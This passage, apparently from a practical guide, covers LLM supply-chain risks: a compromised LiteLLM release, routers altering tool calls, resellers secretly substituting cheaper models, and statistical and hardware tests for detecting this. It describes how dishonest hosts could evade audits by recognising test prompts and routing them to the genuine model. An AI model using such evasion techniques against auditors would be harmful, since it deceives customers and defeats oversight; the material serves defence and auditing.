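LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March, but attackers compromised it again. LiteLLM acknowledged that its own pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0, on 21 October 2026. This version also stole credentials, and it could load tools for controlling a machine remotely. LiteLLM withdrew it and has since changed how it signs releases.

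The March attackers bypassed the normal release process and published straight to PyPI. Customers could in principle have rejected those versions by accepting only releases from that process. That check would not have caught the October malware, because the malware carried LiteLLM's real signature.

Routers can also change requests because of ordinary bugs rather than attacks. In July 2026, two LiteLLM releases moved some system instructions to a different part of the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sent through Bedrock. The answers remained correct, but the provider could no longer reuse its work on earlier parts of a conversation. According to LiteLLM, daily spending rose to two or three times its usual level for the customers who reported the problem. This increase was one of the few signs that the requests had changed.

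### Direct connections and pinned packages

The simplest defence is to connect directly to the provider, which removes the router and everyone who can tamper with it. The retailer then has to write its own software for switching to a backup model and keep a separate account with each provider. It may not need instant switching for a batch of product descriptions that can wait an hour.

If the retailer runs its own router, it should pin the package, as it does with model files. A pinned installation would not have updated to the malicious releases automatically. LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made copy of the software with everything it needs to run, was unaffected by the March attack for this reason, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

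Pinning a version also keeps its flaws. In August 2026 LiteLLM fixed a flaw that let anyone with a login to the router make it send its provider keys to an address they chose. A retailer that never updates would still have that flaw. A reasonable policy is to wait a few days before installing routine releases and to install urgent security fixes sooner, after checking them.

### Answers signed by the provider

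Pinning does nothing about a dishonest operator. Luo and colleagues propose sign-c, a system in which the provider signs part of each answer before the router receives it. The provider's software calculates

*b* = ⟨*s*, *t*, *H*(κ(*q*)), *H*(κ(*c*))⟩

and signs *b* with its private key. Here *s* and *t* identify the session and the turn in the conversation, *q* is the request, and *c* contains the answer's tool calls and its reason for stopping. The function κ puts these into a standard form, so that harmless reformatting by the router makes no difference, and *H* calculates a content hash.

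A small program on the customer's machine recalculates *b* from what arrives and checks the signature. If the router has changed a tool call, the hashes differ and the program rejects the answer. The session and turn numbers stop the router from reusing an old signed answer. The program also rejects an unsigned answer from any provider known in advance to sign, so the router cannot avoid the check by removing the signature.

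In the tests, sign-c blocked every altered tool call and rejected none of 694 unaltered answers. It added a median of 2.97 milliseconds, or 0.0167% of a typical 17.8-second response. For a kettle text that takes two seconds, the same delay would be about 0.15%.

For publishers, the main weakness is that sign-c doesn't sign ordinary prose. Routers often reformat prose slightly, so a signature covering it would cause the program to reject legitimate answers. The kettle text would therefore be unprotected in a normal reply. The retailer might protect it by having the model return it inside a tool call, such as one that saves a description, because sign-c covers everything in a tool call. Luo and colleagues didn't test that use.

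The larger obstacle is that providers have to take part. Liu and colleagues found no major provider that signed its tool calls in April 2026, and *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* still described such signatures as missing in October.

### A router that its operator cannot read

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a router called AEGIS that doesn't need the provider's help. The part that handles readable text runs in an enclave, an area of a computer that even the machine's owner can't read or change. Accounts, billing and the choice of provider stay outside the enclave.

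Before sending anything, a program on the retailer's machine requests an attestation containing a signed hash of the enclave's software, and compares that hash with the hash of inspected code. If they match, the encrypted connection ends inside the enclave, where the operator can't access it. The enclave forwards requests and answers byte for byte, so AEGIS protects prose as well as tool calls.

The inspected code is 851 lines long, short enough to review carefully. AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, 2.0 more than the same router without an enclave. Opening each session added another 12 milliseconds. A 4-megabyte request, which might contain product photographs, took an extra 183 milliseconds.

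AEGIS is a research prototype. It can't translate between providers' request formats, which is one of the main conveniences of an ordinary router. The operator can still see the length and timing of messages, which may let an attacker reconstruct some of the text. The retailer must also trust the hardware and whoever inspected the code. AEGIS protects the path to the provider, but doesn't prove which model the provider runs.

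| Defence | Protects ordinary prose from a dishonest router | Who has to adopt it | Measured delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct connection | Yes, by removing the router | Retailer | None added |
| Pinned packages | No; prevents unexpected changes to the retailer's own router | Retailer | None for each request |
| sign-c | No, unless the text is inside a tool call | Provider and retailer | 2.97 ms per call |
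| AEGIS | Yes | Router operator and retailer | 5.7 ms per small request, 12 ms per session |

A retailer that needs an outside router today can at least compare its own records with the provider's. If the router uses the retailer's own Bedrock account, and the retailer has turned on Bedrock's log of prompts and answers, that log contains what the model wrote. The retailer's software can compare each logged request with the one it sent and each logged answer with the one it received. An added brand name would show up as a difference, and a rewording step would show up as a request the retailer never made. This isn't possible with access bought from a reseller, because the provider's log belongs to the reseller, who may also be serving a different model from the one advertised.

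## Resellers that sell one model under another's name

A reseller can cheat its customers by swapping in a different model from the one they paid for, even if it doesn't edit any text. For example, the household goods retailer might pay for GPT-5 and publish kettle texts written by a much smaller model.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues at CISPA, a German research centre for information security, checked three resellers for this practice. They published their audit, *Real Money, Fake Models*, in March 2026 and later revised it.

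### The shadow API audit

An API lets one program send requests to another. Zhang and colleagues use the term "shadow APIs" for third-party services that sell indirect access to developers' models and offer it in regions where the developers restrict access. The definition excludes documented cloud channels, such as Amazon Bedrock, and routing platforms that disclose what they do, so the results don't apply to either.

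To find such services, the researchers started with 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 AI conferences. The code for 92 of these papers used a hosted model, and 21 of those 92 did so through a shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub for other projects using the same addresses, and repeated the search until no new services appeared. They ended up with 17 services and 187 papers, mostly by authors in places such as China, where access to some models is restricted.

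They chose three of the services, which they call A, E and H, for closer study because these were popular, publicly accessible and sold all the models they wanted to test. Between September and December 2025 they tested 24 endpoints, made up of the same eight models at each service: three from OpenAI, three from Google and two from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

### How LLMmap identifies a model

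Asking a model for its name is an unreliable way to identify it. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) found that an open model called openchat_3.5 identified itself as ChatGPT. Models often make this mistake because their developers trained them on another model's answers. A seller can also put any name in the system prompt.

Their tool, LLMmap, identifies a model from the way it answers, in four steps:

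1. It sends eight questions, chosen from about 50 candidates. The candidates included "Who created you?", harmful requests that reveal how a model words a refusal, and sentences that mix languages. Good questions get different answers from different models, but similar answers from the same model under different system prompts and settings.
2. A text-processing model turns each question and its answer into lists of numbers that represent their content.
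3. A small neural network combines all eight pairs into one list of 384 numbers, called a signature. During training, the network learned to give similar signatures to answers from the same model and different ones to answers from different models.
4. LLMmap compares the signature with a database of known models and names the closest.

Zhang and colleagues measured how close two signatures, *u* and *v*, were by their Euclidean distance, *D* = √Σ(*uᵢ* − *vᵢ*)². If signatures had only two numbers, the distance between (2, 5) and (5, 9) would be √(3² + 4²) = 5.

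In the original tests on 42 models, LLMmap identified the correct model 91% of the time. Accuracy was 81% for models whose answers were not used to train the network. A version that could only choose from a fixed list reached 95%. Zhang and colleagues added 18 newer models and tested the tool on six endpoints of their own, three of which secretly served a different model. LLMmap wrongly flagged a substitution in 3% of trials and missed one in 5%.

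LLMmap has two weaknesses in an audit. If the seller uses a model that isn't in the database, the closest match will have the wrong name. A seller that recognises the test questions can also send them to the genuine model and everything else to the cheap one. Pasquini and colleagues found that disguising the answers to two kinds of question cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half, although it recovered when they switched to other questions.

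### Eleven mismatches in 24 endpoints

| Service | Matched a different model | Matched the named model, but with an unusually large distance | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| E | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| H | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 11 (45.83%) | 3 (12.5%) | 10 (41.67%) |

"Unusually large" means more than 1.25 times the distance that the researchers measured for the developer's own service.

At service H, the endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini most resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Services A and H sold endpoints as DeepSeek's reasoning model, but the answers matched the version that doesn't reason before answering. Four of the 11 endpoints matched a larger or newer model from the same developer, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. These mismatches are harder to explain as fraud, because a seller would rarely gain from such a substitution. LLMmap may have misidentified closely related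 models, or a supplier may have mislabelled its models.

The endpoints sold as GPT-5 by services A and E matched GLM-4-9B, an open model with only 9 billion weights. That match is doubtful because both endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on competition mathematics, which is unlikely for such a small model. The endpoints may have used a stronger model missing from the database, or mixed GPT-5 with another model.

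### Gemini 2.5 Flash on a medical test

A model can match the expected fingerprint and still answer less accurately than it does on the official service. Gemini 2.5 Flash's fingerprint matched at all three services, but its accuracy on MedQA, a set of 1,273 medical exam questions, fell from 83.82% at Google's own service to an average of 36.95% at the resellers. Its accuracy on a legal test also fell by more than 40 percentage points.

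Zhang and colleagues suspect that, to save money, the sellers ran the genuine model with its "thinking" (the reasoning it generates before an answer) switched off or shortened. The three services had almost the same results, which suggests a common cause. This might be, for example, a shared supplier or a setting that all three handled the same way, but the audit could not establish the cause.

A retailer might not notice a substitution by reading its kettle texts, because a cheaper model can do easy work almost as well as a more expensive one. When the researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B directly, it came within 2 percentage points of GPT-4o-mini on a set of science questions. It fell far behind only on the mathematics test, where it got 3% correct and GPT-4o-mini got 14%.

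### Different behaviour, substitution and intent

Zhang and colleagues separate three conclusions that readers of such audits often merge:

- **The endpoint behaves differently.** A lower test score can show this, as can a statistical comparison of the answers with official ones. The model may still be the right one. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, found that changed settings alone could make some genuine models fail such a comparison.
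- **The seller's endpoint probably runs another model.** This needs a fingerprint that matches a specific alternative. If the seller charges for one model and the fingerprint matches another, the researchers call it a "deceptive model claim".
- **The seller meant to deceive.** None of the tests can prove this. Service E buys from more than 54 suppliers, so its operator could pass on a mislabelled model in good faith. Proof would have to come from something like the seller's routing records or internal messages.

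The audit's 45.83% figure refers to 11 mismatched combinations of a seller and a model, though people sometimes quote it as showing that nearly half of all calls or services were fraudulent. The researchers did not measure what share of customers' ordinary calls went to the wrong model. All three services had some endpoints that passed as well as some mismatches. The three were not a random sample of the 17, let alone of the whole market. The paper also rates 11 endpoints as "high risk" on a combined score, but this is a different set, which includes Gemini 2.5 Flash at service H.

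### Why a seller might substitute

The main incentive for resellers is to save money. At the prices in the audit, a billion output tokens cost $10,000 from GPT-5 and $420 from DeepSeek's chat model. A reseller that sent half of its GPT-5 requests to the DeepSeek model would cut its bill from $10,000 to $5,210 and could still charge every customer for GPT-5. Miao and colleagues point out that the risk of getting caught has historically been low.

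Substitution also hurts honest resellers. Zhang and colleagues compare the trade to a "market for lemons", an economist's term for a market, such as the one for used cars, where only the seller knows the quality. Buyers who can't recognise an honest reseller won't pay extra for one, so a reseller that pays full price for GPT-5 may lose its customers to a rival that doesn't.

Some substitutions may have more ordinary causes. A supplier can run out of capacity or close, and the reseller may move its customers to whatever is available. All 17 services in the audit frequently changed suppliers without giving customers clear notice.

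### Later tests and the question of price

Two later studies found similar problems. *KBF* (2026) flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six platforms, mostly ones that sold expensive closed models. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Nine gave answers measurably different from the official ones for at least one model. When they repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of seller and model, seven gained or lost a flag.

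The studies disagree about whether a reseller's price indicates its quality. Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and loss of accuracy and concluded that price is no guide to quality, but they tested only 24 endpoints, too few to rule out a link. Wu and colleagues flagged seven of the ten resellers that undercut the official price, compared with two of the ten that matched or exceeded it. If price made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. These results make a low price a modest warning sign, though paying more guarantees little.

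The advertised price can also be misleading. Five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. At one of them, Wu and colleagues could confirm from the account balance that customers paid for the extra tokens. The reseller may have added hidden instructions to the requests or inflated the count.

### Kimi K2: the right model, run badly

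A host can also deliver poor results while running the model it advertises. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and many companies host them openly. In 2025 it released K2 Vendor Verifier, a free test for comparing these hosts, because their performance varied and customers couldn't easily check it, according to the company's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025).

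The test sends a host 4,000 requests and compares the resulting tool calls with those from Moonshot's own service. One measure is whether the model makes tool calls at the right moments. If *P* is the share of the host's tool calls that the official service also made, and *R* is the share of the official service's tool calls that the host also made, the score is

*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The other main measure is how many of the tool calls have a valid format.

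SourcePulse's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* lists hosts' scores for overall similarity to the official service, from 92.87% for NovitaAI and 89.39% for Groq down to 70.49% for Nebius and 48.93% for AtlasCloud. A faster version that Moonshot runs itself scored 99.26%. Each score summarises differences in several counts, so a score of 49% doesn't mean that half the answers were wrong.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how such a gap can arise without any deceit. vLLM is free software for running models. When an engineer ran Kimi K2 on it, the test produced only 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's service. The engineer found three faults:

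- vLLM dropped a setting that makes the chat template add the marker for the start of the model's answer. Without the marker, the model often continued the user's text instead of replying.
- vLLM converted empty messages into a format that the template couldn't handle, so stray code ended up in the model's input.
- vLLM discarded tool calls whose identifiers differed slightly from the official format.

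Moonshot corrected the template, and the engineer proposed changes to vLLM. Valid tool calls rose to about 1,000, but more than 300 remained invalid, mainly because the model called tools that weren't listed in the request. Moonshot's own service prevents this by restricting which tokens the model can output, which vLLM couldn't do. Groq was working on a similar restriction and had meanwhile improved its detection of failed tool calls, according to a reply in its forum thread *Moonshotai/kimi-k2-instruct-0905 errors with tool calls*.

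Wrong sampling settings caused many of the other complaints Moonshot received. Its own service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top_p of 0.95 in thinking mode. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes the test's successor, which also covers images, programming and long answers. Long answers help to reveal damage from quantization that doesn't show in short ones. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can find faults before customers do.

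Low precision alone isn't a sign of cheating. Moonshot designed Kimi K2.6 to run with 4-bit weights, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*, so a host that uses 4 bits is serving the original.

### Choosing a supplier

For a closed model, the retailer should buy from the developer or a documented cloud channel. Developers' terms forbid the resale that shadow APIs depend on, so a developer can cut off a reseller's account at any time. Four of the 17 services had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues revised their paper. A contract would also be hard to enforce against most of these services, because individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of them. Company registration is necessary but not sufficient, since a registered company ran service H and four of its eight models still had mismatches.

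Buying from an independent host is normal for an open-weight model, and the retailer should ask how well the host runs it. If the developer publishes a test like Moonshot's, the host should be able to show recent results for the exact version it sells. The retailer should also compare the host's kettle texts with those from the developer's service, because a host can do well on tool calls and badly on prose, or the reverse.

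### What to put in the contract

The promise "We provide Kimi K2" is too vague to enforce. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) breaks a claim about a hosted model into five parts: the model family, the version, the numerical precision, the settings and the behaviour of the interface. A contract can cover all five, along with the supply chain and the right to test.

| Subject | Possible term |
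|---|---|
| Model and version | The host serves the exact version named, and uses a substitute only if the retailer has agreed to it |
| Precision | The host states the precision of the weights and whether it matches the developer's release |
| Settings | The host applies the retailer's settings or returns an error |
| Interface | The host uses the developer's chat template and passes the developer's tool-call test, if there is one |
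| Supply chain | The host names every company that handles the requests |
| Testing | The retailer may compare the endpoint with the developer's service at any time |

The remedies shouldn't depend on proof of intent, because the retailer will almost never have any. The contract can instead require the host to investigate and open its routing records if the model fails a comparison under a method agreed in advance. If the cause is a software fault, the host gets a fixed time to repair it. If the records show an undisclosed model, the retailer gets a refund and can end the contract.

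If an agency writes some of the retailer's product texts, its contract needs similar terms. The agency may have picked the cheapest reseller it could find, and the retailer would see only the finished texts.

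## Testing whether an endpoint serves the named model

A retailer that suspects its host of serving the wrong model can compare the endpoint's answers with answers from a source it trusts, called the reference. Because one model gives varying answers to the same request, the retailer has to find out whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. Statisticians call this a hypothesis test. It starts from the assumption that, for every request *x*, the endpoint and the reference produce each possible answer *y* with the same probability:

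*Q*(*y* | *x*) = *P*(*y* | *x*)

*P* stands for the reference and *Q* for the endpoint. The test turns the answers into a single number and flags the endpoint if chance alone would rarely produce one that large.

A false alarm occurs when the test flags an honest endpoint, and a missed substitution occurs when it passes an endpoint that serves another model. Researchers usually fix the false-alarm rate, often at 5%, and then compare how often each test detects a real substitution. A 5% rate is high for routine checks, because a retailer that tested an honest host every week would get two or three false alarms a year. The retailer should therefore repeat the test before accusing the host.

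### Where the reference comes from

For an open-weight model, the retailer can download the developer's files, check their hashes and run the model on a rented machine. It can then generate as many reference answers as it wants and compute the model's exact probabilities for any text.

For a closed model, the retailer can test a reseller only against the developer's own service or a documented cloud channel. It has no independent reference for testing the developer, so at best it can compare the developer's endpoint with how that endpoint behaved in the past.

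Miao and colleagues designed their test for checking resellers of both closed and open models. They prompt a model to pick at random from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, and which ones they favour differs from model to model. The researchers ask five such questions 50 times each and compare the counts with a stored profile of 1,000 answers per question from the trusted service. For each of the four models whose costs they studied, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, more than 99.5% of the decisions were correct. A profile cost at most $0.96 and each audit less than 5 cents.

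That accuracy applies when the reseller passes on the customer's settings unchanged. With small changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a shorter output limit, the test wrongly flagged the genuine Claude model in up to 31% of audits, and some of the other models often failed too. A reseller could also easily recognise 250 requests to pick a letter or a number and send them to the genuine model.

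### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out the comparison of endpoints as a formal hypothesis test. They measured the gap between two sets of answers by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which needs a score for how similar two texts are. Their score, *k*, counts the positions at which both texts have the same token or character. For answers to the same prompt,

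MMD = average *k*(two reference answers) + average *k*(two endpoint answers) − 2 × average *k*(one of each)

Suppose two reference answers to the kettle request match at 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two endpoint answers. If mixed pairs, with one answer from each source, also match at 12 positions on average, the MMD is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If they match at only 9, it is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To test whether 6 is unusually large, the software can shuffle all the answers into two random groups and recalculate the MMD many times. It flags the endpoint if fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 6 or more.

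In the main experiments, the researchers asked models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia text in five languages and collected 10 answers to each, or 250 per model. The median detection rate was 77.4% for models that had been quantized or that added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-made. When one model was swapped for another, the test detected every swap except some within Meta's Llama family, where the rate was about 75% for close relatives.

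In summer 2024 the researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, at nine companies. They flagged 11 as different from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and Amazon Bedrock's failed several. By the test's measure, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection and says the company knew nothing of the work before publication.

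As with the resellers, these results did not show that the flagged endpoints ran the wrong model. For example, Perplexity's answers seemed less varied than the original model's, which a lower temperature could explain. Programming and chat prompts exposed more differences than the Wikipedia snippets did, so a retailer should test with requests like its own. This is affordable, since even the most expensive audit cost less than $1.

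### The rank-based uniformity test

Gao and colleagues' test repeats every prompt ten times, which a dishonest host could notice. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, need only one answer per prompt. They can therefore use ordinary requests, which they took from real conversations with ChatGPT. The test has four steps:

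1. The auditor sends 100 different prompts to the endpoint and collects one answer to each.
2. The auditor runs the reference model locally and generates 100 answers to each prompt.
3. Software scores every answer. At each position, the reference model ranks all possible tokens from most to least probable, and the score is the average logarithm of the chosen tokens' ranks. In the kettle example, "kettle" has rank 1 and contributes 0, while "jug" has rank 3 and contributes 1.10.
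4. For each prompt, the software finds where the endpoint's score falls among the 100 reference scores.

The result of the last step is

*r* = (number of lower reference scores + *U* × number of equal ones) / 100

where *U* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the endpoint's kettle text scores higher than 93 reference texts and ties with none, *r* is 0.93. When the endpoint runs the same model in the same way, *r* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A different model tends to push the values together, for example towards 1 if it often chooses tokens that the reference model considers improbable.

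The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how unevenly the *n* values are spread, after the software has sorted them from smallest to largest:

ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ [(2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*₍ᵢ₎]²

With 100 prompts, the smallest value should be near 0.005, the next near 0.015 and so on up to 0.995. ω² increases as the values deviate further from this pattern.

The researchers varied the share of requests that went to a substitute from 0 to 100% and averaged the detection rate over all shares. For substitutes with 4-bit weights, the rank-based test averaged 64% for a small Llama model, 59% for Mistral 7B and 39% for Gemma 2 9B. Gao and colleagues' test averaged 63%, 50% and 21%. Neither test worked well on 8-bit versions, where the rank-based test averaged about 5% for Mistral and Gemma, no better than its false-alarm rate on an endpoint serving the named model.

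A trivial difference in output can cause a false alarm. In a live check of Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service, the MMD test flagged the endpoint every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After the researchers restored the space, the rate fell to 21%. The rank-based test flagged the endpoint in only 19% of trials, even with the space missing.

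### If the host diverts 10% of requests

A host that wants to save money without getting caught might send only a tenth of the retailer's requests to a cheaper model. If *R* stands for the cheaper model, the retailer receives the mixture

*Q* = 0.9*P* + 0.1*R*

Suppose the right model's kettle texts average 80 words and the cheap model's average 90, with a standard deviation of 20 words in both cases. If the retailer knows the reference average accurately, the number of answers it needs for a 5% false-alarm rate and a 95% detection rate is

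*n* = (1.645 + 1.645)² × 20² / (ε × 10)²

where ε is the share of diverted requests. If the host diverts everything, *n* is about 43. If it diverts 10%, the average rises only from 80 to 81 words and *n* is about 4,300. The difference is ten times smaller, but random error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so the retailer needs 10², or 100, times as many answers. The retailer produces that many texts in half a day. Over so many texts, however, a slightly different mix of products could also move the average by one word.

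Looking for individual odd answers may take far fewer samples. If each answer has a 10% chance of coming from the cheap model, the chance that *n* answers include at least one from it is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which reaches 95% at 29 answers. But a tester may still fail to detect that answer, because nothing in the text marks its origin. For example, the cheap model may describe a kettle in a way that the right model easily could have.

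Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, call an answer that would be unusual for the named model a "tell". If a share *q* of the cheap model's answers are tells, the number of answers that gives a 95% chance of at least one tell is roughly

*n* = ln(20) / (ε × *q*) ≈ 3 / (ε × *q*)

With 10% of requests diverted, that means 60 answers if half of the cheap model's texts are tells and 300 if a tenth are. The right model also occasionally writes a text that looks like a tell. If 1% of its texts do, 60 answers from it have a 45% chance of including at least one. The retailer has to count the tells and flag the host only if there are more than an honest host would produce, which takes a larger sample. If the two models write so similarly that there are few clear tells, the retailer has to compare averages instead, which requires the hundredfold larger sample.

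Zhang, Zhang and Qin tested for substitution by asking models for random digits and similar strings. They simulated diverting requests between 17 models on OpenRouter, using the models' real answers. For a typical pair of sufficiently different models, 32 answers were enough to rank a batch with 10% diverted as more suspicious than an honest batch 95% of the time. Matching that rate at 5% diversion took 64 answers. A stricter version, with its threshold fixed in advance, used 80 answers and detected a 30% diversion in 85% of cases on average. That average excludes 54 of the 272 pairs, which were too hard to tell apart.

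They also compared companies that hosted the same open-weight model and could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of hosts. They attributed this to differences in quantization and serving software.

### API-TAIL

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test that looks for odd answers while allowing for differences in settings between honest hosts. Hosts choose their own temperatures and default system prompts, often without documenting them, and these choices tend to make all the answers somewhat more or less predictable. A substitute that handles a tenth of the requests instead adds a few answers that the named model would be very unlikely to give.

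The test needs the named model's weights. It calculates each token's surprisal, −log *p*, which is high for improbable tokens. With the kettle probabilities, "jug" has a surprisal of 2.30. The average to expect at that position is the entropy, 0.90, so "jug" is 1.40 above it, while "kettle" is 0.39 below. In text that the named model wrote, these differences largely cancel out. For a whole answer, the score is

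*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

where *s*ₜ is the surprisal of token *t*, *H*ₜ the entropy at that position and σₜ² the variance of the surprisal. If all 30 positions in a short text had the kettle probabilities, the bottom of the fraction would be about 3.1. The score would pass 3, the test's cut-off for an odd answer, when the surprisals added up to about 9.2 more than expected.

The software first tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one that brings the sum of the batch's scores closest to zero. This removes most of the shift that the host's settings cause. It then counts the odd answers, those with a *z* above 3. To set the threshold, the researchers ran the named model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For each one, they found the count that at most 5% of batches exceeded, and they used the highest of these counts. With 200 answers, the threshold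 was between 5 and 8, depending on the model and answer length.

They tried the test on 26 honest endpoints that served Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B through OpenRouter. No endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. To simulate diversion, they mixed real answers from substitute models with answers they had generated from the named model. With 200 requests and answers of up to 400 tokens, the detection rates for Qwen3.8-27B included these:

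| Substitute | 5% diverted | 10% diverted | 25% diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

When 10% of requests are diverted, about 20 of the 200 answers come from the substitute. In this setting, the test flags the endpoint if more than five answers are odd. DeepSeek's model easily produces that many. The previous Qwen release, as its developer serves it, is harder to detect because the newer model could plausibly have written its long answers, and doubling the number of requests did not help. The same release was easier to detect from an outside host, presumably because of how that host ran it. In 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute,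 named model and answer length, the test detected at least 69% of the 10% diversions.

An audit cost less than 16 cents in requests and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. The test also reacts to changed instructions. One endpoint openly adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of audits with long ones.

The researchers also ran the MMD and rank-based tests on short answers, with thresholds high enough to accept the same legitimate configurations. Neither test detected any of the 10% diversions to the main substitute for either model, while API-TAIL detected 33% of them for Qwen and 89% for Gemma. These results warrant some caution because the API-TAIL team adapted the older tests itself. The team gave the MMD test two answers per prompt instead of the usual ten, although a separate check on Qwen with ten answers per prompt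 also detected nothing.

### The case against testing from outside

Before these newer results, Cai, Shi and colleagues argued in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that no test based on a service's answers was reliable against a determined host. They gave three main reasons.

Quantized models can be hard to distinguish from the originals. Researchers trained classifiers on thousands of texts to separate four models from their 8-bit versions, and the classifiers were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing. Exam scores were no more useful. Llama 3 70B answered 78.2% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its 8-bit version answered 77.8%. Gao and colleagues' test detected some fully quantized large models, but when only 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit version, it flagged the host about as rarely as it would flag an honest one.

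The second is diverted test traffic. As with LLMmap's questions, a host can recognise well-known exam questions or repeated prompts and send only those to the genuine model.

Their third reason is that log probabilities, which they consider the strongest evidence available from software, are noisy. The same model returned slightly different values on different hardware and software. Hosts can also stop returning log probabilities, and four of the 11 services in the researchers' March 2025 survey returned none.

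The later tests partly address the problem of diverted test traffic. The tests by Zhu and colleagues and by Mei and colleagues use ordinary requests and need only one answer to each, so the host has no repeated question to recognise. The retailer could also apply API-TAIL to the kettle texts it has already bought, after setting the threshold on similar requests, and the host would then have no separate test traffic to divert. But Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their method against a host that knows exactly how it works. Such a host could use the genuine model only for requests on which the cheap one is likely to give odd answers.

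API-TAIL also avoids the problem of noisy or missing log probabilities, because the auditor calculates them from the returned text on their own machine.

Detecting quantization remains largely unsolved. The rank-based test missed most 8-bit substitutes, and API-TAIL treats several lower-precision versions as legitimate. That is sensible for a retailer that only wants the right model, but it doesn't help one that has paid for 16-bit weights. Both tests also need the model's weights, so neither can check a reseller of GPT-6 Astra.

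### Attestation

Cai and colleagues recommend having the host's hardware prove what it is running. This relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer like the enclave in the AEGIS router. A hosted model needs this protection on both the main processor and the graphics processor. In the design that Cai and colleagues describe, it works as follows:

1. The main processor starts a protected virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer. An encrypted channel connects it to the protected memory of the graphics processor.
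2. As the virtual machine starts, the hardware records hashes of the core of its operating system and its start-up files. A program among those files then checks the disk that holds the rest of the software.
3. The software that runs the model calculates a hash of the weights and checks that it matches the one registered for the model's name.
4. The same software creates a pair of keys, so that customers can recognise it and open an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area.
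5. The hardware signs a report containing the recorded hashes. The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of published, inspected code.

If all the checks succeed, the retailer knows that the registered weights generated its kettle texts. A host can't evade the checks by recognising test questions, because the proof doesn't depend on the answers. The checks also fail if the host quantizes the model, since an 8-bit copy has a different hash from the 16-bit original.

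The developer of a closed model could take part by publishing a hash of the weights instead of the weights themselves. Customers could then confirm that the same name always gets them the same weights, but they would still have to trust the developer about what those weights are.

Cai and colleagues measured the cost with Llama 3 8B on one NVIDIA H100 graphics processor:

| Measure | Without protection | With protection |
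|---|---|---|
| Delay before the first token, one request at a time | 65 ms | 71 ms |
| Delay before the first token, 64 requests at once | 68 ms | 79 ms |
| Tokens per second, one request at a time | 117 | 99 |
| Tokens per second, 64 requests at once | 971 | 943 |

The last row matters most for a busy host, and the loss there was under 3%. If a kettle text has 110 tokens, this machine would take about 19 minutes to generate a day's 10,000 texts, with or without protection. The measurement covers one small model on one processor, so it doesn't show how large the loss would be for a large model spread over many processors.

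As with AEGIS, the retailer must still trust whoever inspected the code and the companies that make the hardware, because a flaw in a processor or a leaked signing key could make a false report look genuine. It must also trust whoever supplied the expected hash of the weights. Like a signature, attestation can't show that the weights are free of a backdoor, and it doesn't stop an ordinary router from altering the answers.

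NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell processors support confidential computing, but the host has to set it up and let customers check the signed reports. Cai and colleagues see this dependence on the host as the main obstacle. A host can use confidential computing to protect customers' data without proving which model it runs, so a retailer comparing hosts should ask for the signed report, the source code behind the recorded hashes, and evidence that the code checks the hash of the weights.

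### Zero-knowledge proofs

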